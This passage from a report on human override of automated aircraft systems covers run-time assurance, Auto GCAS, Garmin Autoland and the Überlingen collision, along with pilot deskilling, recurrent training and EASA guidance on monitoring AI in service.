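The crew still has about 20 seconds to intervene before the safeguard acts, so adding it does not take away their override.

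*Certified Control* (2021) describes the general form of this design, called the Simplex architecture. Engineers define a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system back to safety. The simple controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of that region. The Boeing 777 similarly has a complex flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

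*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that designers can calculate the safe states in advance or have the monitor predict during the flight where the fallback would take the aircraft. They can also choose between switching controllers completely and changing the commands only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the second, more gradual method to an F-16 research jet, using a mathematical technique called control barrier functions. A gradual correction disturbs the flight less, but a pilot may not notice it, so the display has to show it.

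Engineers can gather evidence about a safeguard far more easily than about a crew. For an autopilot fault that occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the earlier calculation showed that they would need to test 30,000 crews without a failure. A computer could test a safeguard against 30,000 simulated faults in three weeks, at one minute each. But the simulations would cover only the conditions that the engineers thought to include.

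### How an automatic safeguard can fail

A monitor can respond only to what its sensors measure. If it shares a faulty sensor with the autopilot, both may register a normal flight. A radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, gives no warning of a cliff ahead. An automatic protection can also cause an accident if it acts on false data, as MCAS did when its only active sensor gave a false reading. The applicant therefore has to list what each sensor can't detect, and show that no single fault can give false data to both the monitor and the autopilot.

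A monitor can also switch when nothing is wrong. On a normal approach, the aircraft sinks at 12.4 feet per second, and the formula above gives a switching height of about 118 feet. The safeguard would break off every landing, so the approach needs a different condition, such as a deviation of one dot from the correct path. In the 200-foot example, the aircraft reaches that deviation 1.7 seconds after the fault. With another half-second for switching, it levels off at just under 100 feet.

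One-dot deviations also happen in gusty wind, and each would now cause a needless go-around. If that happens once in 1,000 hours, and only one in a million of these go-arounds ends in a crash, they cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the whole allowance for a catastrophic failure condition. The simulator runs therefore need many hours of fault-free flight in bad weather, as well as thousands of failures.

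The fallback may also start too late, even if the monitor works correctly. Suppose ice has reduced the pull-up in the dive from 0.2 g to 0.15 g. The recovery now needs 1,035 feet, but the monitor still triggers it at 926 feet, and the aircraft hits the ground. The switching condition therefore has to allow for the worst state the aircraft may be in when the fallback takes over, with the heaviest load, the least available thrust and some ice. A more cautious condition causes more false switching, so the applicant has to weigh that risk against the risk of switching too late.

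Machine learning might help to choose when to switch to the fallback. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a trained switching rule consistently outperformed a hand-designed one in a high-fidelity flight simulator. However, the experiments covered only fallbacks that never return control. A learned rule also adds a hard-to-verify component to the part of the system that was supposed to be simple. An applicant would still need a fixed outer boundary at which the fallback engages regardless of the learned rule's output.

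### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital terrain map and works out whether a recovery is still possible. At the last moment, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help a pilot who has fainted during a hard turn. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted this way and his F-16 went into a dive. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system pulled the aircraft out.

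By early 2019 the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft, and the count has risen since. This is strong evidence that an automatic safeguard can work when human override can't, because an unconscious pilot can't detect the danger or respond to it. The count excludes cases where the system failed to act or acted wrongly, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

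The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The recovery therefore starts so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. Pilots can also interrupt it with a switch on the control stick.

This override is useful even though it comes far too late for most pilots to diagnose anything. A conscious pilot who sees that the map is wrong can cancel the pull-up, and an unconscious pilot doesn't need to act. The default action also helps because a false pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from danger, although it could hit another aircraft flying in formation above. MCAS pushed the nose down, so a false activation at low altitude took the aircraft towards the ground.

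### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland takes over the whole flight when a pilot can't continue. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. According to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026), it chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control and lands. It was first certified in May 2020, for a single-engine Piper. Four more models followed in 2026: the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, the Epic E1000 AX and the first two twin-engine jets, the HondaJet Elite II and the Embraer Phenom 300EV.

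Each aircraft model needs its own approval for Autoland. Pilatus began delivering the PC-12 PRO with the equipment on board in 2025, but owners had to wait until September 2026 for Autoland to be certified. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, reports that the final test flights covered everything from activation to engine shutdown.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, on a twin-engine King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. The pilots were conscious but left Autoland on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

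The operating company said that the pilots had considered the cloud, ice, mountains and unexplained pressure loss, as well as the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the system. They could cancel Autoland with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button, according to 50skyshades, but they apparently could not keep the automatic flight and turn off Autoland's other functions. Autoland kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the radio, although neither pilot was incapacitated. The controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio and closed the airport to other traffic. An option to keep the automatic landing but correct the announcement would have given controllers more accurate information.

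According to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), this was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had the system. By the formula for trials with no failures, one success is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent, so confidence in Autoland has to come from its certification tests.

An emergency system also has a lower standard to meet than a routine one. If the only pilot has collapsed and nobody else can fly, a system that lands safely nine times in ten saves most of the people who would otherwise die. The same system would be unacceptable for routine landings with a healthy pilot aboard, so an applicant who wants to remove the pilot can't rely on Autoland's approval alone as evidence.

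### Überlingen: an override that caused a collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Its instructions would have separated them. The sequence below counts from the controller's first order:

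- **0 seconds.** The controller notices the conflict late and tells the Russian crew to descend.
- **7 seconds.** TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew obeys. The Russian crew continues to descend.
- **14 seconds.** The controller repeats the order to descend, without knowing what TCAS has told either crew.
- **35 seconds.** TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb faster.
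- **43 seconds.** The aircraft collide.

The Russian crew used their authority to reject a correct TCAS instruction to climb, although one of the pilots pointed it out. They had reason to, because the controller sounded certain and their documents were unclear about which instruction took priority. The controller was working alone at two stations while colleagues rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines.

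TCAS had coordinated the two manoeuvres, so neither crew could safely change its manoeuvre without the other knowing. This limits the value of an override wherever several aircraft depend on each other, such as when one supervisor manages many drones. The applicant has to test how neighbouring aircraft will respond when someone overrides one aircraft, and specify whose instruction takes priority.

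ICAO later clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Airbus went further and developed an autopilot function that flies the avoidance manoeuvre. The pilot can still disconnect it, but the crew no longer has to decide within half a minute whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

### The case for human authority

The pilots' organisations ECA and IFALPA argue in a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, that AI should only offer a pilot options and indicate its confidence in them. The pilot should choose an option and start any action, and should be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. They consider systems whose reasoning can't be traced unsuitable for aviation, and value human creativity and intuition in situations that the designers did not foresee.

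Requiring a human override is different from requiring that a pilot start every action. Auto GCAS is conventional software, but an AI system that did the same job could meet the first requirement and not the second, because the pilot it rescues may be unconscious. Requiring an override is reasonable wherever an override does no harm, but requiring a pilot to start every action would forbid some safeguards that save lives.

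A joint FAA and industry working group reported in 2013 that pilots manage a malfunction on about one in five normal flights. NASA researchers later used that figure to estimate that crews handle about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident attributed to human error.

This corrects a bias in accident reports, which omit the flights that people saved. But many malfunctions are minor, and the estimate doesn't include how many would have become accidents without a pilot. If one in 10,000 would have, crews prevent about 16 accidents for every one attributed to their errors. If only one in a million would have, about six accidents are attributed to their errors for every one they prevent. Both rates are guesses, and the data can't be used to choose between them.

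The strongest recent evidence for keeping people on board is the study behind EASA's 2025 finding that nobody could yet show single-pilot cruise to be equally safe. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on literature, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Their main reasons included these:

- A second pilot needs about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague has become subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can yet detect every form of incapacitation.
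- A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. Many participants found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period when something went wrong.
- In 80 per cent of crews in one experiment, pilots reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period. Some thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- One pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake came to light only after the other pilot returned.
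- After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand and put on a mask in that time.

The simulator results have limits. Few crews took part in the sleep experiment, and it found no effect of recent waking on their performance. The manufacturers had also not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems that would support a lone pilot. The conclusion is therefore only that evidence for flying with a lone pilot is missing. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper for ICAO by the international federations of pilots, transport workers and controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA), goes further and calls the risks intolerable. It mentions many incidents in which two pilots were needed, but gives no figures.

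EASA plans to develop monitoring and workload-reducing systems for two-pilot cockpits first. That would let engineers compare the equipment with a human pilot before anyone relies on the equipment alone.

The study supports human involvement mainly in problems that develop over minutes and require judgment, such as choosing where to divert. It does not show that a person can stop a violent pitch-down in two seconds. An applicant can accept EASA's conclusion about the second pilot and still use an automatic safeguard for failures as fast as the pitch-down.

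### The case against a universal override

Some engineers think certification rules require a pilot only because their writers assumed there would be one. In an ASTM white paper, *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements*, Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) ask what hazard each US rule for smaller aeroplanes is meant to prevent, and whether an aircraft can prevent it without anyone on board. For instance, the rule requiring a fire extinguisher within the pilot's reach exists so that someone can put out a fire. An uncrewed cargo aircraft can meet that purpose with automatic detection and suppression.

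Under this reading, removing the pilot does not make certification easier. A failure that counts as minor only because a pilot can deal with it may become catastrophic without one, and in this class of aircraft that lowers its permitted probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷. Cook and colleagues therefore see no need to follow suggestions that every safety target be ten times stricter for uncrewed aircraft. The existing process already makes targets up to ten thousand times stricter, but only for the failures that the pilot used to handle.

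This is sound for failures on the list, and it avoids false confidence in an override that nobody could use. But the list may be incomplete, and Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has no guidelines for showing that a list of functions covers every combination of weather, traffic and other conditions. A pilot on board provides some protection against combinations that nobody listed. An applicant who removes the pilot has to replace that protection too, and the calculations for known failures don't measure it.

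Most of the paper's contributors work for companies that build aircraft, including Wisk and Reliable Robotics, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The paper also leaves command authority out of scope, so its argument can show that an aircraft doesn't need a pilot to perform a given task manually, but not that the law should let it fly with nobody in command.

A universal override could also create new dangers. Cook and colleagues note cybersecurity concerns about letting someone on the ground shut down or restart an engine. An attacker may try to send any command available to a remote operator. If stopping the engine in flight is seldom the right action, the aircraft may be safer without that command, or with a lock that allows it only on the ground.

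Under EASA's idea of delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human monitor. Run-time assurance shows that such a system could compare speed, height and position with fixed limits thousands of times an hour, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. It can't be relied on to detect smoke that no sensor measures, or to judge whether the destination is still a sensible place to land. If it is an AI system trained on data similar to that used for the system it oversees, it may also miss the same problems.

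An applicant could gather evidence by running the oversight system alongside human supervisors, without giving it control, and comparing the problems that each caught and the other missed. If the humans caught dangerous problems that the system's sensors or rules don't cover, the system is not an adequate replacement for them. Even if the system missed nothing that the humans caught, the trial proves little unless it included unfamiliar problems that its designers did not write.

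In a safety case, an automatic safeguard can therefore handle fast, well-defined failures, while a person stays in command of decisions that depend on circumstances and leave minutes to respond. The evidence doesn't support requiring an override for every function, or removing people whenever a computer reacts faster. Where an override remains, the applicant should also show that using it at the wrong moment is unlikely to cause a crash.

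### Responsibility without effective control

People may blame an operator for not using an override even when nobody could have used it in time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the makers of the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

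The King Air's pilots came close to this position. They used their legal authority to leave Autoland engaged, and it worked. After a crash, investigators would have questioned whichever choice the pilots had made, asking either why two conscious pilots had not disconnected Autoland or why they had rejected a certified emergency system.

ECA and IFALPA argue that people who remain accountable for AI-assisted decisions must have matching control, understanding and authority. They also warn that unclear liability may lead pilots to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. A supervisor who expects blame for every missed fault, but none for a needless intervention, has a reason to override automation that is working correctly.

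The pilots' principle doesn't require an override for everything, because it is equally consistent with relieving the operator of responsibility for failures that only the machine can handle. An operator who ignored an alert for five minutes should still be held responsible, but not one who had two seconds and no warning.

After the Überlingen collision, much of the early anger fell on the controller. A man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, over the conditions that had left him working alone. Focusing on the organisation, as the court did, was better suited to preventing another accident, because a new controller at the same two desks would have faced the same problem.

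An applicant can settle part of this question before certification. For each failure condition, the safety case should name who or what has to stop it. If trials show that the crew can't, the flight manual should not list that intervention as the crew's duty, and the training should not imply that a competent pilot could do it. The manufacturer is then responsible for the design of the safeguard used instead, and the operating company for maintaining it and staying within its limits.

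## Keeping the evidence valid in service

A certification trial measures particular crews, with particular training, using one version of the automation. A few years later, crews may have gone months without practising a takeover. They may trust automation that has never failed them, and the manufacturer may have updated its software twice. Fewer crews may then use the disconnect button in time, even though the button still works.

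Small changes in service can sharply reduce the share of operators who act in time. In the approach example, the median response time was 4 seconds and 73 per cent acted in time. If lack of practice adds one second to the median, only 61 per cent do. Crews can also drift away from the procedure. Suppose the flight manual tells pilots to disconnect the autopilot by 400 feet, where 97 per cent would act in time, but crews get used to leaving it on until 300 feet. The share falls to 91 per cent, so about three times as many fail to act in time. Because the autopilot almost never fails, the crews see no sign that anything has changed.

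### Which flying skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had practised hand-flying on basic instruments in early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes.

Their control skills held up fairly well. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand on basic instruments strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.

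The experimenters also switched off the alerts for instrument failures and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator is wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
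| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times during the airspeed failure, and one did so 13 times. This matters for override because a pilot who takes over has to work out what is wrong before good control skills can help.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's skills had declined. The copilot also had instructions not to point out problems, which probably made the pilots look worse than a normal crew. A 1971 experiment they describe gives better evidence of forgetting. Its pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and then took another test. They had kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots who use automation keep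 flying, so their skills may fade more slowly.

What pilots think about while the automation flies may also matter. In the 2014 study, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, but 7 per cent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. But weaker pilots may be more easily distracted, and a study of 16 people can't separate the two explanations.

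Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies before and after doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI was introduced. Because the study was observational, changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain some of the drop.

Many aviation professionals expect to lose skills. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey of 231 of them that closed in January 2024. In one of its eight scenarios, respondents imagined being an air traffic controller in 2035 who supervises an AI system, practises in a simulator every three months and intervenes about once a year. A cyberattack then disables the AI in heavy traffic. Of those who answered, 53 per cent were uncomfortable with their ability to cope and 32 per cent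 were comfortable. The scenario got the lowest overall rating of the eight, 3.62 out of 7, and 89 per cent of respondents wanted the risk of deskilling to be regulated.

EASA (2025) listed deskilling among the survey's key findings and accurately described it as a concern. The survey did not test anyone's skills, and respondents did not have to be controllers. Some came through EASA's own AI community, so the respondents may not represent the profession. An applicant can use the survey to explain why operators may resist a new system, but not to estimate how quickly they will forget how to take over from it.

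### Recurrent training for takeovers

US authorities have encouraged manual flying for more than a decade. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the FAA noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flight in training and normal operations. A joint government and industry group made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation stay proficient in manual flight. The agency also had little ability to find out how often they flew manually.

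The binding US rule is narrower and requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A pilot can meet it for years without taking over from failing automation. The rules for nuclear reactor operators are closer to what human override needs, because they combine a minimum number of shifts with an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events. Operators who work too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties.

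Manual flying practice alone would mostly maintain the skills that fade least. Casner and colleagues recommend practicing navigation and fault diagnosis more often, and suggest that computer-based simulators might be enough. The practice also has to include unfamiliar problems. Pilots who said their airline's recurrent training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than other pilots, possibly because the training repeats a few well-known failures.

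An airline may also have less reason to pay for such practice as the automation improves. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that uses people and an automatic checker to find errors, and that weighs the cost of keeping people skilled against the harm from missed errors. With the least informative checker, people and checker together caught 86.8 per cent of errors, and people caught 75.0 per cent when the checker first failed. With the most informative checker, the two together caught 99.3 per cent, but people caught only 21.5 per cent when it first failed, because the organisation had stopped routine practice.

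These results come from a model, not measurements. The organisation with the best checker also missed fewer errors overall, 8.8 per cent compared with 15.0, so cutting practice was reasonable for it. The same choice would undermine a safety case that relies on the crew's skill when the automation fails. In the model, retraining closed most of the gap after the checker failed, but a crew at 200 feet has no time to retrain.

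The airline therefore has to train crews above the minimum standard, to allow for forgetting. Suppose crews lose 10 per cent of a measured ability each month, and new training takes four months to have an effect. To stay at or above the minimum until then, they have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the minimum. The 10 per cent rate is hypothetical, so the airline would have to estimate its own by retesting crews after different intervals.

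### What to record in service

A monitoring plan has to cover the overrides that operators made and those they should have made.

| What to record | How to obtain it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each override, with the automation's mode and the phase of flight | Recorders on the aircraft and in the ground station | Problems concentrated in one mode or place |
| Time from the start of the fault to the effective action | Reconstruction from recorded data, because the operator may not know when the fault began | Slower responses |
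| Time left when the operator acted | Comparison with the time available for that fault | Successes that were nearly failures |
| Whether the override was right | Review by pilots and engineers, including the operator's own account | Confusing displays or distrust of the automation |
| Overrides that were needed but did not come | Automatic search of every flight for limits exceeded while the automation stayed engaged | Inattention or misunderstanding |

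Reviewers should ask separately whether the automation was faulty and whether the operator had good reason to think so. If several crews disconnect healthy automation because of the same misleading display, the manufacturer should change the display. An operating company that punishes crews for such overrides may discourage necessary ones too.

Small companies will see too few faults to learn much by themselves. At 10⁻⁵ faults per hour, a fleet of 20 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year will have about one fault every 20 months. A fleet of 1,000 will have 30 a year, so the manufacturer should combine the records of all its customers. Even in the combined records, a missed intervention may appear only after a crash. A better early warning is how much time crews have left when they intervene. If they used to act with 3 seconds to spare and now have 1, the override is getting weaker even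 though every crew still succeeds.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The number of overrides depends on how often the automation fails, what share of the failures operators catch, and how often they override it unnecessarily. Very different fleets can therefore have the same override rate, as in these invented examples:

| Per 100,000 flight hours | Faults that need an override | Faults caught | Unnecessary overrides | Total overrides | Faults missed |
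|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable automation, attentive operators | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Unreliable automation, inattentive operators | 40 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| Perfect automation, distrustful operators | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because either the automation or the operators' attention may have changed. Searching the flight data for missed faults helps, but it can find only faults that show up in that data.

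Unannounced simulator checks measure the operators' share directly. Pilots already visit a simulator for recurrent training, so the airline can add an unexpected fault to some of these sessions and compare the results with the certification trial. Suppose none of 60 crews failed in that trial, and 5 of 60 fail two years later. If the underlying failure rate had not changed, all five failures would occur in the later group only about 3 times in 100. The airline would have good reason to suspect a decline if the two tests were equally hard.

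The checks also need sessions without a fault. Gan and Gan propose a standard measure of how well people tell errors from good work:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of fault-free runs overridden)

Here z is the inverse of the Φ in the time calculation and converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Crews who catch 90 per cent of faults and override 5 per cent of fault-free runs score 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Crews who catch 95 per cent but override half of the fault-free runs score only 1.6. They catch more faults because they override so often, and a check that contained only faults would rank them above the first crews. Gan and Gan calculate that estimating d′ to within about 0.25 (one standard error) takes roughly 100 runs with errors and 100 without, so an airline would have to pool results from many crews.

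Repeating the check without the automation's advice can help explain a poor result. Crews who diagnose the fault well without the advice, but miss it when a display shows that all is normal, probably trust the automation too much. Crews who fail both with and without the advice may need practice in diagnosis.

### What EASA asks for

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers much of the recording. Under objectives SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant should choose the data to record and set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. Other objectives call for an AI system that can monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence level stay within specified limits. EXP-09 calls for data that can be used afterwards to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user.

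EASA expects the recording to run for as long as the AI is operating, not just when someone intervenes, so an analyst can also look for cases where someone should have overridden the AI but did not. EASA also distinguishes between the operating company's monitoring of its own safety, the applicant's assessment of the design, and accident investigation. If the AI is on board, accident investigation requires a memory that survives a crash.

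None of these objectives includes override times or missed interventions as a metric, or requires unannounced checks of operators. An applicant could satisfy them with excellent data on the AI and very little on whether people can still take over from it. SA-03 allows additional metrics, and an assessor should ask for these. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking how applicants will detect misuse, unexpected behaviour, declining performance and data drift after deployment.

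Issue 02 is guidance, and the formal rules are still some way off. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period for EASA's first AI proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses.

### Changes that call for new trials

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
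| Retrained model | It may fail in situations where operators don't expect it to | Old and new versions on the same recorded flights, then crews facing any new kind of failure |
| Changed alerts | Operators may notice a fault later or choose a different first action | Unexpected failures, with every alert they would set off |
| Wider operating area | Terrain, weather, traffic or link coverage may leave less time | The time calculation, then trials in the worst new conditions |
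| More aircraft per supervisor | The supervisor is busy more often and knows less about each aircraft | Faults at random moments with the new number of aircraft |
| Different operators | They may have less experience or different training | The original trial with people from the new group |

Retraining can make an override less effective even if it improves the AI. Suppose a model fails 10 times per million hours, mostly in fog, and crews who have learned to watch it closely in fog miss 5 per cent of the failures. The retrained model fails only 5 times per million hours, but it fails in clear weather, where crews miss 20 per cent of the failures. Missed failures double, from 0.5 to 1 per million hours.

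According to Halldale, EASA's formal proposal would prevent safety-related AI from learning continuously in service, so each retrained version would at least be a separate, deliberate release by the manufacturer. A table in EASA's concept paper lists which objectives apply again when a developer reuses a model under changed conditions. The monitoring and recording objectives apply to every change listed, but the table covers learning assurance and doesn't settle whether crews need a new trial. A new crew trial may be unnecessary if the old and new versions behave almost identically on recorded flights and fail in the same ways.

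A change of operators is easier to overlook because the aircraft stays the same. Casner and colleagues warn that their results depend on pilots having first mastered manual flying, and that less emphasis on it in training could invalidate those results. An airline that hires pilots who have relied on automation from the start therefore can't assume that those pilots' control skills will last as well.

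Poor monitoring results should also trigger a new trial, even if nobody has deliberately changed anything. The applicant should set the threshold in advance, along with a restriction that applies until the trial is complete, because retraining takes months and the aircraft will be flying in the meantime. For example, if too many crews fail the simulator checks, pilots might have to disconnect the autopilot by 600 feet instead of 400.
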